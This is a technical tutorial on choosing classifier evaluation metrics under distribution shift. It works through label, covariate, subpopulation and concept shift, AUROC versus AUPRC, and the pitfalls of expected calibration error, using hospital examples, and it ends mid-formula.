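# Measuring generalisation under distribution shift: which metrics to use besides accuracy

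## Distribution shift and what a good metric should do

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, and most modern classifiers do this by giving each class a probability. Given a chest X-ray, a model might output 0.83 for "pneumonia" and 0.17 for "no pneumonia". A rule then turns these numbers into an answer, either by picking the class with the highest probability or by raising an alarm above some threshold. The model's confidence is the probability it gives to the chosen answer. To evaluate the model, its developers run it on a test set of labelled examples kept out of training and compare its outputs with the true labels. The usual summary is accuracy, the share of answers that are right.

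Developers normally make a test set by splitting one dataset at random, so the test data come from the same source as the training data and are in-distribution (ID). Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different source, and the difference between the two is a distribution shift. Formally, the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y differs between training and use. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a recommender system trained on users in the United States and then used in other countries, and an image recogniser trained on photographs and then used on paintings. OOD testing takes more thought than a random split because someone has to decide which shift to test. No model can handle every shift, and if the new data bore no resemblance to the old, nothing the model had learned would help.

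### Four kinds of shift

The joint distribution P(X, Y) can be factored as P(Y|X) P(X) or as P(X|Y) P(Y). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes label, covariate and concept shift as the results of holding one factor fixed while another changes. Subpopulation shift also requires dividing the data into groups. All four types of shift can occur in hospitals, and *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes similar cases under more clinical names.

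| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Hospital case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | How common each class is | What the inputs within each class look like | The model moves from a specialist hospital to a clinic with fewer sick patients |
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | The chance of each label given an input | The hospital buys a new scanner |
| Concept shift | The chance of each label given an input | The mix of inputs, in the pure case | Doctors adopt a new diagnostic rule, so the same scan now gets a different label |
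| Subpopulation shift | The proportions of the groups | The data within each group | The hospital starts to serve an older neighbourhood |

Label shift is easy to misread. Suppose a certain shadow appears on the scans of 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, in every hospital. Where 10% of patients are sick, 1,000 patients include 80 sick and 90 healthy people with the shadow, so a shadow means a 47% chance of disease. Where only 1% are sick, the same count gives 8 sick and 99 healthy people, and the chance is about 7%. The disease looks exactly as it did before, yet the right probability for the same scan has collapsed, and a model that still outputs 47% is badly wrong. (The formal definition in Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, keeps P(Y|X) fixed under label shift. That is a slip: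 if P(Y|X) stays put, the classes can only become rarer because the mix of inputs has changed, which is covariate shift.)

The new scanner causes purely covariate shift only if its images carry the same information as the old scanner's. If its resolution is too low to show small tumours, a patient whose image looks clear is more likely to have a tumour than before, so P(Y|X) changes too. Roschewitz and colleagues still classify scanner changes as covariate shift. Castro and colleagues classify them separately as "acquisition shift", because an image is an imperfect measurement of the patient's anatomy and can change even when the anatomy does not.

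Subpopulation shift overlaps with the rest of the table. If the groups are simply the classes, it is label shift. If each group combines a label with some other attribute, it covers spurious correlations, which are links between a feature and the label that hold in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Its training data contained many inked cancers and unmarked harmless moles but few unmarked cancers, the cases that matter most when the model sees a patient before any doctor does.

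In practice, different kinds of distribution shift tend to occur together. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate-cancer model trained on high-resolution research scans of mostly younger men and then used on scans of older patients from ordinary clinical scanners. Both the scanner and the patient mix have changed, and because the two were correlated in the data, the model may even have learned that image quality predicts cancer.

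### The basic metrics

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example of a test set with 1,000 cases, of which 100 are positive. If we treat the positives as sick patients, the model flags 80 of them and misses 20. It wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients and clears the other 810.

| Metric | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of sick patients whom the model flags | 80/100 = 0.800 |
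| Specificity | Share of healthy patients whom the model clears | 810/900 = 0.900 |
| Precision | Share of flagged patients who are sick | 80/170 = 0.471 |
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are right | 890/1,000 = 0.890 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | 0.850 |

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider precision more relevant than sensitivity or specificity to a doctor seeing a flagged patient, because it is conditional on the alarm. Sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the patient's true state, which nobody knows at the time of the prediction.

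Every number in this table depends on the threshold for raising the alarm, but AUROC does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 means no ability to tell them apart and 1 means a perfect ordering. If two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the sick patient has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. Van Calster and colleagues point out that, because only the order of the scores matters, dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though a woman at extreme risk of cancer would then appear safe.

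Three further families of metrics measure different properties. Calibration metrics, of which expected calibration error (ECE) is the best known, measure how closely a model's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the model is well calibrated, about 80% of the cases to which it gives 80% probability turn out true. Worst-group metrics measure performance on whichever predefined group the model handles worst. Abstention metrics measure how many errors remain when the model may decline to answer, and what share of cases it still answers.

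### What accuracy leaves out

Suppose two models each classify 1,000 out-of-distribution (OOD) patients, and each is right on 800. Model A has 90% confidence on 500 patients, of whom it gets 450 right, and 70% confidence on the other 500, of whom it gets 350 right. Model B has 97% confidence on every patient. If the clinic sends every case below 80% confidence to a doctor, the doctor sees 500 of model A's patients, including 150 of the 200 it got wrong, and the other 50 errors never reach the doctor. With model B, the doctor sees no patients, so all 200 errors are missed. Overconfidence like model B's is realistic. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) reports that image classifiers lose a great deal of accuracy on subtypes absent from their training data while their confidence barely drops.

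The two models can also make their errors on different groups of patients. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 patients come from one outlying clinic. Model A might get 80% right there and 80% right everywhere else. Model B might get 100 of the 250 right (40%) and 700 of the remaining 750 (93%), which also gives an overall accuracy of 80%.

D'Amour and colleagues argue that models with the same score from the same training procedure often behave differently. They call a training procedure "underspecified" when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out ID data. A choice as arbitrary as the random seed then determines which model the developers get, and the differences between the models appear only when the data change. They recommend computing metrics separately for each group and on deliberately shifted data, and also checking how a model's predictions respond to small,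 controlled changes to single inputs.

Accuracy also gives a missed cancer and a false alarm the same weight, although almost no clinic would consider them equally bad. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) object to this equal weighting in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*.

### Five tests of a sensible metric

So other metrics are needed. There are many, and researchers often choose among them with little thought. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) examined 138 biomedical imaging competitions and found that in 24% of them the choice of metrics was based on common practice in the field. Theorists have instead drawn up formal lists of properties that a metric should have. The list in *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) includes monotonicity, which means that correcting a wrong answer should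 improve the score. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that weighted F1, a popular metric, fails even this basic requirement. Weighted F1 combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results, weighting by class size. A metric for use under distribution shift should pass five tests, some of which draw on these lists.

A good metric should respond in a known way to each kind of shift, even if its value changes. Accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the proportions of sick and healthy patients. In the worked example, it would fall from 0.89 to 0.85 if half the patients were sick, even though the model treated each kind of patient exactly as before. Readers who know this can allow for the drop instead of looking for a fault in the model. Opitz's check for this, called prevalence invariance, is to multiply the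 counts for one class by some factor and see whether the metric changes. Balanced accuracy passes, and *Metrics reloaded* (2022) recommends AUROC for comparisons across datasets because it is also prevalence invariant. But this check covers only label shift. A new scanner can change sensitivity and specificity, and balanced accuracy with them. Roschewitz and colleagues also warn that a correction meant for label shift can drastically worsen calibration when the real cause is covariate shift.

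An uninformative model should not score well on a good metric. In the worked example, a rule that calls every patient healthy has an accuracy of 0.900, higher than the actual model's 0.890, but its balanced accuracy is only 0.5, the same as a coin toss. Similarly, a forecast that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but, as Flores and colleagues note, useless for guiding decisions. This is why *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats ECE as a secondary diagnostic and relies primarily on the Brier score and log loss, which compare each predicted probability with the outcome. A metric on which an uninformative model scores well may still be worth computing, but only alongside others.

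A good metric's value should not depend mainly on sample size or binning. All estimates carry some noise, which becomes a problem when it is larger than the differences between models. Baygin and colleagues calculate that 7 right answers out of 10 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.93, at the 95% level. Worst-group metrics are exposed to this problem because the worst group is often small. ECE sorts predictions into bins before comparing confidence with accuracy, so the same predictions can get a different score when the bins change.

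We should know when a metric's ranking of models carries over to other data, because people choose models using the data they have but then use them on new data. For accuracy, one well-studied pattern is accuracy on the line, in which models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy, along a nearly straight line. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found this pattern for many models and shifts, and weaker versions of it for other shifts, including some artificial image corruptions and a dataset of tissue slides. Where the pattern holds, ranking models by ID accuracy is a fair guide to their OOD accuracy. We can't assume the same for calibration or worst-group performance, and the best model can differ between benchmarks that are all meant to measure robustness.

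Finally, the metric should bear on a decision, such as whether to deploy a model or which cases to send to a human. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ovarian tumours, for which surgeons must choose between a conservative and a more extensive operation. A commonly recommended rule is to do the extensive one when the probability of cancer reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a cancer patient needed. Clinicians from different countries put reasonable thresholds between 5% and 40%. For this decision, the accuracy of a predicted 10% matters much more than whether a predicted 90% should have been 80%. Flores and colleagues point out more generally that calibration near the decision threshold can be enough, and a calibration error averaged over all patients may not show whether a model is well calibrated there. AUROC is even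 less directly related to the surgeon's choice, and Van Calster and colleagues hold that there is no AUROC threshold above which a model counts as useful. They still list it as essential for a validation study, alongside a calibration plot and a measure of clinical benefit that weighs both kinds of error.

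## Which metrics each kind of shift leaves unchanged

Evaluators often know what will change before they have any new data, such as when the model is moving to a clinic with fewer sick patients or the hospital has ordered a new scanner. They can then work out which metrics could change. Label, covariate and subpopulation shift each leave some part of the joint distribution P(X, Y) fixed, and a metric that depends only on that part keeps its value. If such a metric changes by more than chance would explain, the evaluators expected the wrong kind of shift.

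### Three hospitals

Suppose a model estimates each patient's probability of illness as either 0.8 or 0.2, and raises an alarm at 0.8. Three hospitals use it, each on 1,000 patients. In hospital A, where the developers tested the model, 500 patients are ill, and sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8. Hospital B differs only in prevalence (the share of patients who are ill). It has 100 ill patients, but its ill and healthy patients look the same as those in A. Hospital C also has 500 ill patients, but its new scanner produces worse images. The model still outputs 0.8 and 0.2, but its sensitivity and specificity are both only 0.6.

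| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| Alarms for ill patients | 400 | 80 | 300 |
| Alarms for healthy patients | 100 | 180 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Precision | 80% | 30.8% | 60% |

(With only two possible scores, many pairs of patients tie, and AUROC counts a tie as half. In A the ill patient has the higher score in 64% of pairs and ties in 32%, which gives 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.)

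Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUROC are the same in B as in A. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is lowest in B, so a doctor should trust an alarm least there, even though the model treats each kind of patient exactly as it does in A. The model has become worse at telling ill from healthy patients only in C.

### Label shift

Label shift keeps P(X|Y) fixed. Sensitivity depends only on what ill patients look like, and specificity only on what healthy ones look like, so sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy don't change at a fixed threshold. AUROC compares pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, so it doesn't depend on how many of each there are. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) gives the formal proof.

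Baygin and colleagues also show that AUROC stays the same when only prevalence changes. They drew scores for 100 positive and 100 negative cases, then repeated each negative 99 times, which cut the prevalence from 50% to 1%. The ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) at every threshold, did not change, so the area under it, AUROC, did not change either.

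Accuracy does depend on the prevalence, written here as π:

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

Accuracy therefore rises with prevalence if sensitivity is higher than specificity, falls if it is lower, and stays constant if the two are equal, as *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* points out. Hospitals A and B have the same accuracy only because sensitivity and specificity are equal in the example. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, accuracy would be 80% in A and 72% in B.

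Precision depends on the prevalence as well:

precision = π × sensitivity / [π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)]

When illness becomes rarer, a test with the same sensitivity and specificity gives fewer true positives and more false positives, so its precision falls. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives the example of a test with 68% sensitivity and 96% specificity, whose precision is 94.4% when half the patients are ill and 47.2% when 5% are. Metrics that combine precision with something else tend to change too. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) compares two sets of 20 cases, one with ten positives and one with five, with sensitivity and specificity at 0.6 in both. The F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, falls from 0.6 to 0.43, and the Matthews correlation coefficient, a correlation between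 predicted and true labels, falls from 0.20 to 0.17.

The scores themselves also go wrong under label shift, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. The odds of illness for a patient with features x are

P(ill|x) / P(healthy|x) = [P(x|ill) / P(x|healthy)] × [π / (1 − π)]

Label shift leaves the first factor on the right alone and changes only the second. A score that was correct at the old prevalence therefore needs this correction:

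new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] ÷ [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

In hospital A, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, and the prevalence odds are 1 to 1. In B the prevalence odds are 1 to 9, so the odds for the same patient fall to 4 to 9, a probability of 0.308. This equals B's precision because every alarm has the same score. A score of 0.2 falls to 0.027. Both scores are therefore too high in B. The error affects calibration metrics but not AUROC, because correcting the scores keeps the patients in the same order.

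The correction can also change decisions, depending on the threshold. A clinic that acts on any probability above 50% would act on none of B's patients after the correction, while a clinic with a 10% threshold would act on exactly the patients who raised an alarm before. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) examined 30 medical classification tasks and found that ignoring a change in prevalence can severely damage calibration, the choice of threshold and the estimate of performance. It also found that the prevalence at a new site can be estimated accurately from the site's data, and it proposed a workflow that then adjusts the classifier without any new labels. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) had criticised researchers for concentrating on new training methods and network designs and giving this kind of shift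 little attention.

### When label shift is a fair assumption

All of this assumes that the features of ill patients have the same distribution everywhere. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned that this assumption can fail if the features cause the class, or if the class contains subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates.

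Their example of features causing a class is a golfer who plays only when the weather is pleasant and the diary is free. A model that uses only the weather might predict golf on every pleasant day. If the golfer gets busier, golf becomes rarer, and a larger share of the days without golf are pleasant days with a full diary. The model gives a false alarm on each of these, so its specificity falls.

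Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, accept this objection for the golf example but not in general. In many problems the class causes the features. An infection causes fever and coughing, and when it spreads, more people have it but the symptoms stay the same. When a heating element ages, a factory produces more defective fluorescent tubes, but the defects look the same. They accept the objection about subclasses. In mobile phone fraud, legitimate customers include businesses and teenagers, whose calling habits differ, and if one group grows faster than the other, the false-positive rate can change even though no customer behaves differently.

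Van Amsterdam applies the distinction to medicine. Diagnosis usually means inferring a cause (the disease) from its effects (the symptoms), so a new mix of patients is label shift, which preserves AUROC but not calibration. Prognosis usually means predicting an effect, such as a heart attack, from causes such as age and cholesterol, so a new mix of patients is covariate shift, which preserves calibration but not AUROC.

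To test this, van Amsterdam took 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models from a published review. As predicted, the relative change in AUROC between the original study and the validation varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, with about 8.2 times the variance. But only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models, and the review had no usable figures on calibration, so the half of the theory about calibration went untested. Van Amsterdam also notes that reviews of real diagnostic studies have found that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence. This is probably in part because a specialist hospital's patients are both more often ill and more severely ill, which makes the illness easier to detect. Evaluators can reasonably expect a diagnostic model's AUROC to stay constant, but they still have to check it.

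### Covariate shift

Covariate shift leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, so a model that outputs the true probability of illness for every possible patient remains correct when the mix of patients changes. Van Amsterdam proves this for cases where every kind of patient at the new site was also present at the old one.

Ordinary calibration is weaker, because it only has to hold on average over all patients with the same score. Suppose a score of 0.8 is given to 100 older patients whose true chance of being ill is 0.9 and 100 younger patients whose true chance is 0.7. Then 90 + 70 = 160 of the 200 are ill, so the score is perfectly calibrated. If the model moves to a hospital that sees only the younger patients, 70% of those who score 0.8 are ill, so the score is 10 percentage points too high even though no patient's risk has changed. A calibration test on ID data could not have detected this problem,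 because the errors for the two age groups cancelled out.

Covariate shift can also change accuracy and AUROC without any fault in the model. For example, a model might output the true probability of illness for every patient. At one hospital, half the patients have a 90% chance of illness and half have a 10% chance, so the model's accuracy is 90% and its AUROC is 0.9. At another, the chances are 60% and 40%, and accuracy falls to 60% and AUROC to 0.6 because the patients are harder to tell apart. Prevalence is 50% at both hospitals, the model is perfectly calibrated at both, and no other model with the same inputs could have done better at the second. AUROC can also rise if the new patients are easier to tell apart.

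Van Amsterdam argues that if calibration and AUROC both stay the same at a new site, the site probably differs little from the old one. There is better evidence of robustness when one metric changes as the theory predicts and the other stays the same.

Evaluators can predict the new figures from old data if they know the new mix of inputs. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* weights each old case by how many times as common its input is at the new site. The weighted average of any loss then equals the average loss there. If 30-year-olds are three times as common at the new site, each one in the old data counts three times. The method requires old cases of every kind that will occur at the new site, and P(Y|X) must stay fixed.

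### Subpopulation shift

Subpopulation shift changes the groups' shares but not the data within each group, so every metric computed within a group stays the same. Overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies weighted by those shares, so it changes with them. If a model is right on 95% of one group and 60% of another, its overall accuracy is 91.5% when the second group makes up a tenth of the patients and 77.5% when it makes up half.

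However the groups' shares change, overall accuracy can't fall below 60%. This lower bound is the main attraction of worst-group accuracy as a metric, and it is why *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) can replace "the worst possible mixture" with "the worst group" when defining the goal of training. The bound covers only the groups that the evaluators have measured. *Change is Hard* includes the case of a group with no training data, and if the test set lacks that group too, its accuracy is unknown.

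Other overall metrics behave less simply. Overall sensitivity is an average of the groups' sensitivities, weighted by each group's share of the ill patients, so it changes when those shares change, which is Webb and Ting's point about subclasses. Overall AUROC isn't an average of the groups' AUROCs, because it also compares ill patients in one group with healthy patients in another. Evaluators who expect subpopulation shift are better off keeping the figures for each group and recombining them for the new mix where the metric allows it.

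### Concept shift

Concept shift changes P(Y|X), and no metric is guaranteed to stay the same under it. If doctors reversed a diagnostic rule, so that every case once labelled ill was now labelled healthy and vice versa, a model's accuracy would fall from 80% to 20%. A metric may happen to stay the same under a milder change.

Hospital C is a case of concept shift with respect to the scores. In both A and C, 500 patients score 0.8 and 500 score 0.2, but a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of illness in A and a 60% chance in C. Monitoring only the scores would not reveal this change. It would suggest a problem in Hospital B, where the number of alarms drops from 500 to 260, even though the model discriminates as well there as in A.

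*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* proves more generally that, without some restriction on how the labels may change, no procedure that uses labelled data from the old site and unlabelled data from the new one can guarantee calibration. There are always two possible new sites that look identical without labels, and any procedure will have a calibration error of at least 0.25 on one of them.

The remedy is to collect labels. Among 100 alarms with known outcomes in hospital C, about 60 patients would be ill, compared with the 80 implied by the score. That gap of 20 is much larger than the sampling error of four or five patients.

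### AUROC or precision-recall measures for rare classes

A precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity (also called recall) at every threshold, and AUPRC is the area under it. The usual estimate is average precision, which averages the precision at each threshold, weighted by the sensitivity gained there. A random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5 at any prevalence, but its AUPRC is roughly equal to the prevalence.

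Saito and Rehmsmeier favour precision-recall plots. In their example with 20 cases, accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are 0.6 on both the balanced and imbalanced datasets, while precision falls from 0.6 to 0.33 on the imbalanced one. They conclude that the unchanged metrics do not reveal the poor performance on the imbalanced dataset. The advice remains common. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that AUROC can be deceptive when negatives are plentiful, because even many false alarms are a small fraction of all negatives. *VAE-Inf* (2026) cites Saito and Rehmsmeier in calling AUPRC the more informative metric.

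Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) argue in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* that class imbalance does not inflate AUROC. They simulated three classifiers of different quality on datasets of 10,000 cases, with one positive for every 1, 9 or 99 negatives, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Each classifier's typical AUROC stayed the same at every ratio, as did the ranking of the three. AUPRC changed drastically even though the classifiers were the same. In their view, AUROC estimates how well a model separates the classes, whereas AUPRC describes the model on one dataset with one prevalence.

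Average precision in the three hospitals is 0.74 in A, 0.27 in B and 0.56 in C, so it ranks B, where the model works as well as before, below C, where it has deteriorated. Correcting for the random baseline, which is 0.5 in A and 0.1 in B, does not fix this. Subtracting the baseline gives 0.24 for A and 0.17 for B, which makes B look worse, and dividing by it gives 1.5 and 2.7, which makes B look better. Richardson and colleagues tried both corrections and a third that rescales the range. None removed the effect of prevalence, because the size of that effect depends on the shape of each classifier's curve.

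A more elaborate rescaling, the precision-recall-gain curve, sets the random baseline to zero at any prevalence. *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict where species live, uses it to compare common species with rare ones. However, the area under the curve has no lower limit. One model had a median of 0.87 across species and a worst score of −71.6, so *SAGE* reports medians.

Prevalence is the same for every model on a single test set, so there the dispute comes down to which errors matter. According to *Resolving power* (2023), the two metrics always agree on the order of two models if one model's curve lies above the other's throughout. They can disagree when the curves cross, and AUPRC then favours the model that does better among the highest scores. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derive the reason from a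 pair of formulas:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / alarm rate(t)]

Here t runs over the scores of the positive cases, FPR(t) is the share of negatives that score above t, and the alarm rate is the share of all cases that score above t. AUPRC divides by the alarm rate, which is small at high thresholds, so it gives more weight to false alarms at the top of the ranking.

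An example with four patients shows that average precision is more sensitive than AUROC to the top of the ranking. If the patients, from highest to lowest score, are healthy, ill, healthy and ill, AUROC is 0.25 and average precision is 0.5. Swapping either the top two or the bottom two raises AUROC to 0.5. Average precision rises to 0.75 with the top swap but only to 0.58 with the bottom one.

Whether that preference is desirable depends on the use, not on how rare the positives are. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false alarms are expensive and only the top of the list matters, as when chemists pick a few molecules for costly trials. They recommend AUROC for cancer screening, where a missed case is the worst outcome, because the ill patients most likely to be missed have low scores. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 claiming that AUPRC is better for imbalanced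 data. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only works that do not make it.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, choosing models by AUPRC favours groups in which the positive class is more common. In simulations of two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, improving AUPRC step by step mostly helped the higher-prevalence group, and in one version AUROC for the other group fell. The evidence from real data is weaker. On four public datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, and the bias towards the higher-prevalence group grew with the difference in prevalence.

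A clinic cannot work out from either area how many false alarms to expect. A model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a balanced accuracy of 92.5%, but with one diseased image per 100 normal ones it produces about 50 false alarms for every 9 true ones, a precision of 15%. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, designed a competition around this problem, in which teams had to find early cancerous changes in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. The hidden test set had 23,176 normal images and 3,232 diseased ones, a much higher proportion of disease than doctors see in routine checks, so the organisers repeatedly drew samples with 100 normal images for each diseased one. They reported AUROC, AUPRC and the precision at 90% sensitivity. Several of the 11 teams' models separated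 the classes well overall, but precision remained low for most.

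## Estimating calibration error from a limited test set

Evaluators can't tell from one patient whether an 80% chance of illness was the right prediction, because the patient is either ill or healthy. They therefore pool cases with similar confidence and count how often the model was right. Expected calibration error (ECE), the most widely used calibration metric, does this by sorting predictions into bins. Its value depends on the choice of bins and the number of test cases as well as on the model, so it is easy to misread when the data change.

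### Computing ECE step by step

The evaluator first sorts the predictions into bins by confidence. For each bin, the evaluator works out the average confidence and the accuracy, and takes the gap between them. ECE is the average size of these gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the cases:

ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / n) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b and n is the total. For example, 1,000 predictions might fall into three bins like this:

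| Confidence | Cases | Right answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 200 | 120 | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| 60–80% | 300 | 195 | 0.70 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| 80–100% | 500 | 410 | 0.92 | 0.82 | +0.10 |

ECE is then 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.075. A reliability diagram plots the same figures, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated model's bins lie on the diagonal, and overconfident bins lie below it.

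ECE ignores the signs of the gaps, so it can't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but the weighted average of the signed gaps can. Here that average is +0.055, which is the average confidence (0.78) minus the overall accuracy (0.725), so it doesn't depend on the bins. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* proves that the true calibration error is at least the absolute value of this difference. A large difference is therefore good evidence of miscalibration, but a small one doesn't rule it out, because overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another.

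### Top-label, class-wise and full calibration

The table above uses the model's confidence in its chosen answer, which gives top-label ECE. An evaluator can also bin the probability of one class, such as "ill", and compare it with how often that class occurs. Class-wise ECE does this for every class and averages the results. If there are only two classes, both classes give the same error, because the probability of "healthy" is one minus the probability of "ill".

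The choice matters a great deal in the previous section's example of three hospitals, where the model gives every patient a score of 0.8 or 0.2 for "ill".

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the chosen answer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| **Top-label ECE** | **0** | **0** | **0.20** |
| Share ill among patients scoring 0.8 | 80% | 30.8% | 60% |
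| Share ill among patients scoring 0.2 | 20% | 2.7% | 40% |
| **Calibration error of the "ill" score** | **0** | **0.256** | **0.20** |

In hospital B, top-label ECE is zero, although only 31% of the patients who score 0.8 for illness are ill. The model is far too confident when it predicts illness and not confident enough when it predicts health, since 97.3% of the patients it predicts to be healthy are healthy. Its confidence is 0.8 in both cases, so all 1,000 patients share a bin, however narrow the bins are, and the errors cancel. To detect these errors, the evaluator has to use the "ill" score, where the gaps are 0.492 for the 260 patients who score 0.8 and 0.173 for the 740 who score 0.2, with a weighted average of 0.256. Both scores are too high, so the signed average is also 0.256. In hospital C, one score is too high and the other too low, and the signed average is zero.

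Top-label ECE leaves out even more when there are many classes. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a system that assigns a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. Top-label ECE measures the calibration of only the 50% prediction, but the patient's treatment may depend on the 10%. Class-wise ECE covers every class, but its upper bound shrinks as the number of classes grows. The error for a class can't exceed the class's frequency plus its average predicted probability. Both average 1/K over K classes, so class-wise ECE can't exceed 2/K. A value of 0.002 is therefore close to perfect with two classes but the worst possible with 1,000.

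Full calibration, the strictest version, requires that among all cases given the same complete list of probabilities, each class occurs as often as the list states. Few test sets are large enough to check this. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) divides the possible lists for K classes into m^(K−1) bins, where a larger m makes the bins finer. With ten classes and m = 10, that is a billion bins. The paper also defines a compromise that checks only the k highest probabilities.

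The name "ECE" can refer to different formulas. Kumar and colleagues square the gaps before averaging and then take the square root, which gives large gaps more weight and raises hospital B's error from 0.256 to 0.29. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) weights each bin by its width instead of its number of cases. With two equally weighted bins split at 0.5, hospital B's error would be 0.33. Readers can't compare two published values without knowing which formula, bins and probabilities produced them.

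Under all of these definitions, a forecast that gives everyone the average risk is perfectly calibrated, even though it can't distinguish people at high risk from people at low risk. In hospital B, a model that gave every patient a 10% chance of illness would have a calibration error of zero, which is lower than the real model's.

### Why a perfectly calibrated model scores above zero

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, and a bin contains 67 predictions with 80% confidence. On average 53.6 of them will be right, but in any one test set the number might be 50 or 58. ECE uses the absolute size of each bin's gap, so these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling.

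The size of the effect follows from the binomial distribution. If each prediction in a bin has a probability p of being right, the observed accuracy has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n_b). For a roughly normal distribution, the average absolute deviation is √(2/π) times the standard deviation, so the expected gap is

√(2p(1 − p) / (π × n_b))

The table gives this value for 15 bins with equal numbers of cases, assuming for simplicity that p is the same in every bin.

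| Test cases | 95% accuracy | 80% accuracy | 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.015 |

Every model in this table is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a shift makes the task harder, so that accuracy on 1,000 cases falls from 95% to 50%, and the model lowers its confidence by exactly the right amount. Its measured ECE still more than doubles. If the new test set has only 200 cases, ECE rises to 0.11, about five times its old value. A larger test set makes the same model look better calibrated. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* used test sets of 24 cases in four bins, for which the expected gap at 50% accuracy is about 0.16, and therefore interpreted its binned results only in aggregate.

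Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, prove that the bias depends on accuracy. For a squared gap in a bin with n_b cases, they show that sampling adds

[Var(A) + Var(C) − 2 Cov(C, A)] / n_b

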